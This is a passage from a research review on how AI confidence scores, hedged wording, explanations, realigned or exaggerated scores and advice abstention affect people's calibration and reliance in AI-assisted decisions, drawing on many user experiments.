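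The experiment does not prove that the AI's numbers caused the change. Nobody completed all three stages without an AI, and every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence. Practice alone can make people more confident. The researchers reply that practice would not explain why some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. However, regression to the mean would also produce that drop. A better test would randomly assign people to AIs that are equally accurate but show different average confidence, and measure whether people's confidence moves toward the AI's.

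People's confidence in their final answers ought to depend on the AI. Among the 90 participants whose AI acted as an advisor, average confidence in the final answer was, on average, within 3 points of the AI's, compared with 8 points for the initial answer. About 88% of those final answers agreed with the AI, so it was reasonable for participants to adopt its confidence along with its prediction. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were also more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

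Showing uncertainty may also lower people's confidence in themselves. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's output. People's average confidence in themselves was 4.25 in the baseline condition and 3.96 when the display marked uncertainty in the relations within the AI's reasoning. The paper suggests that the marks made the task look more complicated. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't show whether the lower ratings were closer to people's real ability.

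### Acting on the comparison

People seem to weigh the AI's chances of being right against their own. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants could hand a task to an AI or do it themselves. They delegated more when they had just rated the AI as more accurate, and less when they had just reported more confidence in themselves. Each rating predicted their choice even after the researchers accounted for the other.

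But those ratings were people's own beliefs about the AI. Showing the AI's confidence as a number may have less influence. In the trivia tournament, Gor and colleagues found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether players switched to its answer. Kovach and colleagues found that even telling people how accurate an AI was for each kind of recommendation barely changed how they used its advice.

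One reason may be that probabilities do not influence decisions in proportion to their size. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller:

w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

With a γ of 0.71, an earlier estimate for Americans, people weigh a stated 90% as if it were about 79%, and a stated 10% as if it were about 17%. If that is right, people will follow a very confident AI less than they should, even when they believe its number.

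In one of two experiments by Nizri and colleagues, 150 people saw a forecast of the chance of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Standard recalibration cut the expected calibration error of the forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008, but the researchers conclude that this was not enough by itself to make people's decisions follow the forecasts more closely. They had to alter the displayed numbers to allow for how people weigh probabilities.

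But a closer match between forecasts and decisions is not always an improvement. Someone planning an outdoor wedding might sensibly move it indoors if the chance of rain is above 30%, and so treat 40% and 90% alike.

Even users who respond correctly to displayed confidence may gain little. Nizri and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which displayed confidence helped people trust an AI at the right times but did not by itself improve their joint decisions. One factor was whether people had enough knowledge that the AI lacked. For the same reason, the variable AI is useful only to a person who can answer more than 55% of its low-confidence questions correctly.

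### When outcomes arrive late or never

The most encouraging results come from experiments that showed participants the right answer after every question. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions, only six of which gave people feedback on outcomes. The paper notes that people learn well from accurate, prompt feedback and poorly from noisy or late feedback.

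Jones and colleagues found that people learned to avoid a bad advisor only when they got feedback. When people saw the right answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the chatbot that had always been right and 48% for the one that had always been wrong.

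Their paper also lists reasons feedback is scarce outside the laboratory. People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing its errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application may be rejected for reasons unrelated to the AI's help in writing it, and some historical and personal questions never get a definite answer.

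Even a short delay can make it hard to learn which advice was bad. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval strategy game with one AI advising on attack and another on defence. They made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and half of them saw each AI's confidence. After a bad result, players often misjudged which of their decisions and which AI had caused it, then changed parts of their strategy that had little to do with it. A doctor or investor who waits months for a result has a much harder problem, because these players could watch the score during the game.

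Acting on an AI's estimate can prevent the outcomes that would show it was wrong. A loan officer who rejects every applicant the AI scores as unlikely to repay will never find out how many of them would have repaid. If the AI's estimates for these applicants are too low, her records will contain no evidence of it.

Small errors in displayed confidence are hard to detect even with perfect feedback. Suppose an AI shows 80% on every answer but is right only 70% of the time. It will get about seven of every ten answers right, but an AI that really was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer right in almost a third of runs of ten. A user would need to know the outcomes of roughly 140 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap by the usual statistical standard. In the reinterpretation experiment, 50 were enough because the scores were so informative.

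Training people with feedback and then removing it might solve part of the problem. The second photograph experiment comes closest to testing this, because people had feedback during practice but not afterwards. They continued to distrust the overconfident AI through the next 30 tasks, but this didn't make them more accurate. This learning also depends on the AI staying the same. A user who has learned to subtract ten points from the AI's stated confidence will underestimate the AI once the developer has corrected its overconfidence.

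Before releasing an AI, developers can check its confidence against thousands of cases with known answers, which an individual user can't do. It therefore makes more sense for developers to correct the number in advance than to leave users to work out what it means. Developers would also need to keep checking it against new cases, because an AI that is well calibrated on one hospital's X-rays may not be on another's.

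## Expressing uncertainty through wording and explanations

Developers can correct a displayed confidence score, but chatbots usually answer in prose without one. Users then judge how sure the AI is from its tone, the length of its answer and the reasons it gives. These cues may have little to do with how likely the answer is to be right.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating the probability of each possible next piece of text. When it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability it gives that letter can serve as a measure of its confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this probability, which readers don't see, with the confidence readers infer from the text. They ran two main experiments with 301 people.

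In the first, 122 people each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Their ratings therefore measure confidence in the AI, not in an answer of their own. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

The models' own confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the readers' AUC was only about 0.6. On the exam questions, readers also had roughly twice the models' calibration error, mainly because they expected too many answers to be right. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the AI's answers on it.

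The choice of questions may explain part of the overconfidence. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged evenly from low to high, so the experiment had an unusually large share of hard questions. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who reasonably expected 85% would look overconfident by 22 points. The choice of questions can't explain the poor discrimination, because raising confidence in every answer by the same amount doesn't change the AUC.

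Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the text sounds more certain than the model's own confidence figures justify. One is that developers train chatbots on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that once a model has given an answer, it may write whatever text best fits that answer.

### Longer answers

In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations of three lengths for another 179 people. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

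People were more confident in the AI's answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single sentences.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly. But most participants knew too little about the exam subjects to judge the reasons, so they had to rely on other cues, such as length. People who can explain an answer at length often know more, so it makes some sense to apply that rule to a chatbot. The rule failed here because the researchers told the models how much to write.

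Koch suggests that a long, fluent explanation also makes readers feel that they understand the subject themselves. The experiment can't test this, since its questions were only about the AI's answers.

### Saying "I am not sure"

The second experiment also varied the models' wording, so that they wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" regardless of their actual confidence. Readers' confidence followed these phrases closely for all three models.

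The researchers then estimated what would happen if the phrases matched the models' real confidence, by keeping only the ratings where they already did. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" at a confidence of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

| Model | Calibration error: model | Readers, ordinary text | Readers, matched phrases | AUC: model | Readers, ordinary text | Readers, matched phrases |
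|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched phrases closed much of the gap, but nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that worked this way. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data they used to test the method, which overstates how well it works. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.20 and the AUC 0.65, still better than with ordinary text.

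Better judgments of the AI did not lead to better answers. On the exam questions, people also chose their own answer after seeing the AI's. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. Someone who learns that an answer is probably wrong still doesn't know which of the other three is right.

Asking a model to express doubt can also change the reasons it gives. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version of the explanation ended by recommending a different, wrong answer. In another experiment with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their ordinary explanations in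 a more confident or less confident tone, and the results were similar.

Openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." also reduced over-reliance in a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). That alone doesn't show better judgment, because a hedge can also make people reject right answers. Steyvers and colleagues used first-person phrases too, but did not compare them with impersonal ones such as "this answer is uncertain", so their results can't show whether first-person wording matters.

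### Adding an explanation to an answer

People usually see a chatbot's answer and its reasons together. In the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students saw them one at a time while solving up to 16 visual puzzles each.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

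Participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanation was either a few lines of text from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced a different model. There was no sign that explanations helped people catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and had disagreed with them, participants were right 34% of the time both before and after the explanation.

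No participants answered a third time without seeing an explanation, so repetition may have caused some of the rise in confidence, as it did for the students in Fujisaki and colleagues' study. With 27 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on accuracy. All participants read that the AI had been about 76% accurate, but this was the average for two models. The model that wrote the text explanations had solved only 10 of 16 puzzles, so the 76% figure gave participants reason to trust it too much.

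### Probabilities or reasons

The same paper reports two experiments in which people saw the AI's advice together with the question. A separate group of only 20 students saw each format and answered ten questions, six of which the AI got right.

| Task and format | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: AI explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
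| Visual puzzles: probabilities | 76% | 38% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions: answer only | 63% | 28% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions: AI explanation | 89% | 48% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions: expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions: probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, people without an AI were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with an AI, including those who saw only its answer or a heatmap, scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group shown probabilities for each possible answer scored highest, but the differences among the four were not statistically reliable. The gap in catching errors was larger (38% against 16%), but each figure comes from only 80 decisions, and the overall test narrowly missed significance (p = .055).

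The researchers also calculated afterwards that a simple rule would have scored 69.5%. The rule took the AI's answer when its highest probability was well above the second highest, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. People could therefore have made better use of the probabilities they saw.

On the logic questions, which came from a law-school admission test, AI explanations clearly won. That group was the only one to beat the AI's own 60%. These participants agreed with the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong, so they had not simply become more willing to follow it. (The paper prints the same overall test result for accuracy and for corrected errors, probably by mistake, but separate comparisons between the groups also favour AI explanations on accuracy.)

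The language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were unlikely to help on this task. The poor result is due more to those inaccurate numbers than to the use of probabilities as a format.

The researchers suggest that people can easily compare a written argument with a written question, but have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The two experiments also used different models and explanations of different quality, so this remains a guess.

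### When the evidence is one click away

Warren and colleagues asked 208 participants to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw the verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents they could click open to check the verdict. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Instead of an explanation, a third group read a sentence restating the verdict and percentage.

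Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, then rated their confidence in that decision. The type of explanation made no reliable difference. Average confidence was 5.70 out of 7 with explanations of the verdict and 5.78 in both other groups. But when the AI's stated certainty was high, people were slightly more confident and used the verdict 63% of the time, compared with 47% when it was low.

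Responding to the percentage did not help them, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI's verdicts were no more likely to be right when its certainty was high. The percentage was also hard to interpret. The researchers had based it on how evenly the model spread its probabilities over "true", "false" and "not enough information", but when the AI called the windmill claim false with 31% certainty, most readers would take that to mean the claim was probably true.

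Participants still used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and only 36% of its wrong ones. Most read the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In the group without explanations, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so some people treated the explanation as a substitute for the documents. This didn't make them rely more on wrong verdicts. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

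People use links to outside sources much less. Warren and colleagues describe another experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. When answers listed sources, people still over-relied on the AI less and were more confident in their own answers, so a list of sources can reassure people who don't open any of them.

(The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints the fact-checking experiment as a chapter, so the two count as one piece of evidence.)

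An earlier fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), compared the effects of explanations and retrieved passages of evidence. People who got only explanations were less confident than people who got passages, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Explanations therefore don't always produce the most confidence, and the lower confidence in this study didn't better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

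### Pointing to the doubtful passages

An interface can also show where the AI's uncertainty comes from. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the uncertainty explanations quoted the passages that had most raised or lowered the AI's certainty. People who read these explanations used the AI's verdict 52% of the time, compared with 58% for those who read explanations of the verdict, but the difference was not reliable.

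Poor explanations may be part of the reason. For the windmill claim, the AI quoted a sentence saying that a professor had *not* said a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it, and correctly counted this as evidence against the claim. It then quoted the words "will 'never generate'" from the same sentence as a reason for doubt. Some participants found such explanations contradictory and confusing.

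Marks on uncertain passages may also make people less sure of themselves, as in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Heatmaps like those in the puzzle experiments show what influenced the AI's answer, not how uncertain the AI is. An AI can be quite certain about the region that influenced it most.

### Questions, steps and absurdities

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the advice much more widely in *It Matters How You Say It*. They asked 98 people whether 40 claims were true. After answering, participants could ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time, and then revise their answer and their confidence. The advice came in eight forms, including plain evidence, a step-by-step argument, a probing question and a deliberately absurd text.

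Accuracy rose from 56% to 72% overall, and confidence rose with every form of advice, including those that did not reliably improve accuracy. The clearest case is probing questions, such as "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" for the claim that Phil Knight created ASICS. These questions took people 18 seconds longer than plain evidence and increased their confidence without improving their accuracy. Such a question is close to a reconsideration prompt, although the mention of Nike is a hint.

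Step-by-step arguments raised accuracy by 22 points, and absurd advice raised it by 18. The researchers suggest that people who notice unreliable advice examine the claim itself more carefully. But the absurd texts contained the relevant facts. One described noble gases as generous and high-class, but also as odourless and colourless, the properties the claim was about. Participants could therefore have become more accurate by ignoring the jokes and using the facts.

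The study tested each form of advice on a different set of five claims, so some of the differences between forms may come from the claims themselves. No participants answered twice without advice, so it is unclear how much of the rise in confidence came from answering a second time. Participants most liked the form that surrounded the evidence with distracting context, but it produced no reliable gain in accuracy.

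### Explanations that made professionals less sure

In most of these experiments, explanations either raised confidence or left it unchanged. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that explanations can also lower confidence, and that this can help. They asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of four flats. For each flat, the agents chose whether to rely on their own prediction or hand the case to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction.

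A randomly chosen group first studied three examples and graphs of how the AI generally used each feature, such as living space or year of construction. In a second experiment using the same approach, 200 people who worked in finance or insurance predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans.

| | Estate agents, no explanation | Estate agents, explanation | Finance workers, no explanation | Finance workers, explanation |
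|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overconfidence | 43 points | 29 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| Cases handed to the AI | 41% | 54% | 53.5% | 59% |
| Final result | Average error of €335,000 | Average error of €184,000 | 63% right | 66% right |

The explanation seems to have helped the agents recognise which flats they would misjudge. They had not learned to price flats better. When they had to choose before seeing any details of a flat, the explanation did not improve their predictions for the flats they kept.

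Von Zahn and colleagues found the effect mainly where the AI's reasoning differed from the participant's own. In their example, a loan officer learns that the AI puts great weight on whether an applicant is a new client. She had paid little attention to this, so she begins to doubt her judgment of new clients and hands more of those cases to the AI.

The agents' results are weaker evidence of insight than they look. A prediction counted as right if it came within 10% of the asking price, and the agents were right only 11% to 14% of the time. Without the explanation, they expected to be right 54% of the time, so almost anything that lowered their confidence would have improved their calibration. The AI alone also had an average error of only €114,000, so handing it more cases would usually have helped, whichever ones the agents chose.

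The loan experiment is a better test because participants rated their confidence in each case. On hard loans, which an earlier group had judged correctly 46% of the time, the explanation lowered average confidence from 67.5% to 61.0%. On easy loans, which the earlier group had judged correctly 80.5% of the time, it lowered confidence from 69.8% to 66.2%. The difference in confidence between easy and hard loans grew from about 2 points to 5. This is a small improvement in discrimination, given that the earlier group's accuracy differed by 34 points between the two sets. People were already underconfident on the easy loans, and the explanation made them more so.

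### Whether the user can check the answer

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider what each explanation let people find out. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, most people could not tell whether the reasons for an exam answer were sound. The logic questions gave readers everything they needed to test the AI's argument, and the fact-checkers had documents to compare with its claims. The estate agents had no answer to check, but they could compare the AI's general reasoning with their own.

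Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and explains each one. A reader who can check the explanations finds a flaw in half of the explanations for wrong answers and mistakenly objects to a tenth of the explanations for right answers.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Chance that the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader finds no flaw | 54 | 20 | 73% |
| Reader finds a flaw | 6 | 20 | 23% |

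If she adjusts her confidence to match, her AUC will be 0.70. A reader who can't check the answers would object to right and wrong ones equally often, so the AI would have a 60% chance of being right whether or not she objected. If a longer explanation made her more confident, it would do so for both right and wrong answers.

Koch similarly proposes that explanations that are merely fluent should raise confidence more than calibration, while those that expose differences between the user's reasoning and the AI's should improve calibration. He based this partly on the findings of Steyvers and colleagues and von Zahn and colleagues, so those findings can't also be used to test it. A proper test would keep the AI, its answers and the length of its explanations the same, and randomly vary whether people can check the explanations. Warren and colleagues gave everyone the documents, and the puzzle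 and logic experiments differed in much more than how easy the explanations were to check.

The thesis that reprints the fact-checking experiment distinguishes explanations that people find convincing from those that reflect how the model reached its answer. Users need the second kind when deciding which cases to hand over. If the loan officer's AI had only appeared to rely on whether a client was new, she would have lost confidence in the wrong cases. Users don't need the second kind to test a logical argument, because a valid argument supports its conclusion no matter who wrote it or why.

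## Fitting the display to the user and withholding weak advice

Most of the displays described so far give every user the same score for the same case. Developers can check that such a score is calibrated without knowing anything about the users. But calibration is an average over all the cases with a given score, and users combine the score with their own judgments, so a calibrated score can still mislead a user who has a particular opinion about the case.

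### When a calibrated score misleads

Suppose an emergency doctor marks each of 400 chest X-rays "doubtful" or "suspicious" for pneumonia. An AI then shows her its estimated probability of pneumonia for each one, either 40% or 60%. If treating a healthy patient is as bad as failing to treat a sick one, she should treat whenever pneumonia is more likely than not.

| Doctor's first opinion | AI's score | X-rays | With pneumonia | Best decision |
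|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 40% | 100 | 10 | Don't treat |
| Doubtful | 60% | 100 | 80 | Treat |
| Suspicious | 40% | 100 | 70 | Treat |
| Suspicious | 60% | 100 | 40 | Don't treat |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 X-rays it scored at 40% show pneumonia, and 120 of the 200 it scored at 60% do. The doctor's opinion is informative too, because pneumonia is more common among the X-rays she finds suspicious (55%) than among the others (45%). But among the X-rays she finds suspicious, those scored at 60% show pneumonia less often than those scored at 40%. This could happen if old scars on the lung tend to fool both the doctor and the AI.

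The best decisions in the table are right for 75% of patients, but a doctor who reasons normally won't make them. If she treats patients with suspicious X-rays and a score of 40%, she will also treat those with suspicious X-rays and a score of 60%, because a higher score looks like stronger evidence. Reasoning this way, she does best by treating everyone except the patients with doubtful X-rays and a score of 40%, which makes her right 70% of the time.

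Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that this can happen with a perfectly calibrated AI and an informed user. It can happen even when the score is the true probability given everything the AI can see, because the user may see something else. They therefore propose a further requirement, human alignment. An answer should never be less likely to be right when the user and the AI are both at least as confident in it:

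P(right | h, b) ≤ P(right | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Here h is the user's confidence in the answer before seeing the advice, and b is the AI's confidence. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation. In the table it is 0.40, because the share of X-rays with pneumonia falls from 80% to 40% when the score stays at 60% and the doctor's opinion changes from doubtful to suspicious.

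Under perfect alignment, a user who always treats higher confidence as stronger evidence can make the best possible decisions. Developers can achieve this alignment by recalibrating the AI separately at each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, a score of 40% would become 10% for a doubtful doctor and 70% for a suspicious one, while a score of 60% would become 80% and 40%, respectively. The doctor could then treat whenever the score was above 50% and be right 75% of the time. The system would have to record her opinion before choosing the score.

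### Does alignment help real people?

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked at existing data from 471 people who had done four kinds of task with advice. Alignment was nearly perfect for recognising cities in photographs, which was also the only task where people's ratings after the advice separated the two possible answers better than the AI's own scores did. This is weak evidence, because the four tasks differed in many other ways.

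In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran their own experiment, recruiting 703 people for a card game, including 302 who only supplied data for realigning the scores. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile, and gave their confidence that it was red. After seeing a calibrated AI's probability of red, they could change their guess.

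The researchers varied alignment by controlling which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile held more than the AI's score implied, and too many when it held fewer. Players whose first guess was the worse bet switched to the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the two more aligned groups. But the groups saw different cards, so their first guesses may have been wrong for different reasons.

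A fourth group gives a cleaner test because its players saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with realigned scores. Realignment cut the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. These players' final guesses were the better bet only about 2 percentage points more often than the least aligned group's. The evidence for an improvement was strong among players whose first guess had been the better bet and weak among the rest, so it is clearer that realignment helped players keep good guesses than that it helped them correct bad ones.

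Alignment might also make it easier to learn from experience when to follow an AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study this through regret, which is how much a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start. If the user has H levels of confidence and the AI has B, then in the worst case regret grows at least as fast as

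√(H × B × T)

Under perfect alignment, a simple method keeps it to the order of

√(H × T × log T)

so the number of AI confidence levels no longer matters. Without alignment, the learner has to find out separately what to do for every combination of the two ratings. If we sort players' confidence in the card game into 4 levels, the AI's 12 possible scores make 48 combinations. With alignment, she needs only one cut-off for each level of her own confidence, 4 in all, and every outcome at that level helps her find it.

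The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on the card-game data and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs had lower regret than one that learned each combination separately, except when predicting incomes, where the chance of a high income didn't rise steadily with the AI's score. Nobody has shown that people learn faster this way. The proof also assumes that the AI never changes and that the learner finds out the right answer after every decision.

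### Displaying more confidence than the AI has

A realigned score is still calibrated. A more radical proposal is to display a score that is deliberately wrong, in order to correct for how people use it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a model to predict how people change their answers after advice. They then searched for the alteration that would make final answers most accurate according to that model. If c is the AI's confidence in the answer it recommends, the altered score is given by

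logit(displayed confidence) = α × logit(c) + β

For example, if α and β were both 1, the screen would show 60% confidence as 80% and 90% as 96%, and no recommendation would appear with less than 73% confidence.

The researchers tested the fitted version on four tasks, each with about 50 Americans, half of whom saw unaltered scores. The altered scores raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a further UK test of two tasks, accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with altered scores.

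The advice was much more accurate than the participants, however. On paintings, for example, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people working alone. Anything that made people follow it more would probably have helped. The experiment doesn't show that exaggeration would help experts, or anyone who is about as accurate as the AI.

Nizri and colleagues adjust a calibrated score to offset the way people weigh probabilities. By the prospect-theory formula given earlier, people weigh a displayed 91% as if it were 80%, so the screen should show a true 80% as 91% and a true 20% as about 14%. The paper's approximation raises scores more at the top of the scale, turning a true 90% into 99.8%, where the exact formula gives 97%.

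They tested five displays in two experiments, the rain-forecast one described earlier and one in which 175 people played loan officers. In both, altering the calibrated scores brought people's decisions closer to the predictions. Stated trust didn't differ reliably between the displays, except for one with random outcomes. The loan officers could gain or lose up to 10 cents on each decision, but the paper reports only their average bonus, so it doesn't show whether altering the scores improved decisions.

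### Objections to altered scores

An obvious objection to altering scores is that it deceives people. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users, and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. They defend the alteration by comparing it to a nudge that helps people understand what a number means. If people treat 91% as 80%, displaying 91% might correctly convey 80% confidence.

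But people also use numbers literally. A doctor may copy the 91% into a patient's record, or work in a hospital that treats everyone above 90%. And prospect theory describes how much weight people give a stated probability when they choose, which isn't the same as what they believe. Someone may believe the 91% and still act cautiously.

Users may also learn to discount the score. In the experiment by Li and Steyvers, people who saw the outcome of every trial learned to correct for an overconfident AI within 50 trials. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback and assumed that people's behaviour stayed the same. If users do learn to discount the score, the method would work only where outcomes are too rare for them to check it, which may often be the case. Nizri and colleagues showed the outcome after each of 20 cases, and trust didn't change reliably between the first case and the last,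 which suggests that discounting may take longer than 20 cases.

Exaggeration could also do harm if the AI becomes less accurate. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the same alteration raised final accuracy by 3.1 percentage points when the advice was 85% accurate, 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 points at 75%. If the advice became less accurate than the users, the exaggeration would lead them to worse answers. Developers could refit the alteration for every new version, but would have to study users' behaviour again each time. Realigned scores also go out of date, but developers can check them against users' first answers and the outcomes, without modelling how people respond to advice.

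### When the AI gives no advice

An AI can abstain on cases where its advice is likely to do more harm than good. Suppose that on 100 difficult two-option questions, a user is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, only the AI is right on 16.5 questions, and only the user is right on 31.5. If she can't tell good advice from bad and switches to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements, she gains 6.6 right answers and loses 12.6. Withholding the advice would keep her accuracy at 70% instead of 64%.

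This benefit could disappear if withholding advice made people less willing to follow the advice they did get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. For one group, the AI advised every time. The other group read that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two decisions chosen at random they saw "No advice available." The researchers compared how often people in each group accepted advice on the last two decisions, when everyone received it.

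| Self-rated financial expertise | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% ("experts") | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically reliable, but the fall among non-experts was not. People's ratings of their own expertise predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy on first answers didn't.

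Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first answer was wrong, experts in the two conditions at first accepted advice about equally often (57% and 61%). Later, acceptance fell to 41% among those who always got advice, but was 67% among those who had experienced abstention. In an exploratory analysis, abstention also had a more positive effect on final accuracy for experts than for non-experts.

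Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another. They cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI's input because engaging with it was too demanding. Experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 against 2.6 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the lower effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, which leaves most of the 15-point difference unexplained.

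All the advice in this experiment was correct, and the AI abstained at random, so the results show how people react when an AI sometimes gives no advice, but not whether withholding weak advice prevents mistakes. People also read a favourable explanation of the policy beforehand, and they might react less well if the AI abstained without explanation.

### Advice on request or only after disagreement

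Designers can also let users decide when to see advice, or show it only when the AI disagrees with them. Kokje tested these options in three preregistered experiments, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. None of these options made people reliably more or less accurate overall than showing the same information from the start.

In the first experiment, 80 people could request the AI's answer. They requested it on only 27% of the pairs, and followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, presumably because they were unsure. They avoided some of the AI's errors by not asking, but also missed correct advice that would have helped.

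In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a rating of how similar the faces were. They asked for it on 13% of the pairs and were then less likely to follow the AI. Kokje suggests people asked for the rating when they already doubted the answer. A request for more information can therefore mean different things, depending on what the user has already seen.

In the third experiment, 86 people answered alone on some pairs and then saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. On other pairs, they saw the AI's answer from the start.

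| Share of all decisions | Advice from the start | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, though the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong after seeing wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Wrong from the start, like the AI, so no advice appeared | – | 1.9% |
| Right | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The design can't catch errors that the person and the AI share, because no advice appears when they agree. On about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, people made the same mistake on their own and received no warning. People also knew that advice would appear only after a disagreement, so when none appeared, they could infer that the AI agreed. If the AI could also abstain, they wouldn't know whether it had agreed or abstained.

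### A triage screen, step by step

An invented example shows how a screen for the emergency department doctor might combine these findings. She has to decide which patients to treat for pneumonia immediately. A radiologist reads every X-ray by the next day without seeing her answers or the AI's, so the hospital can score every decision.

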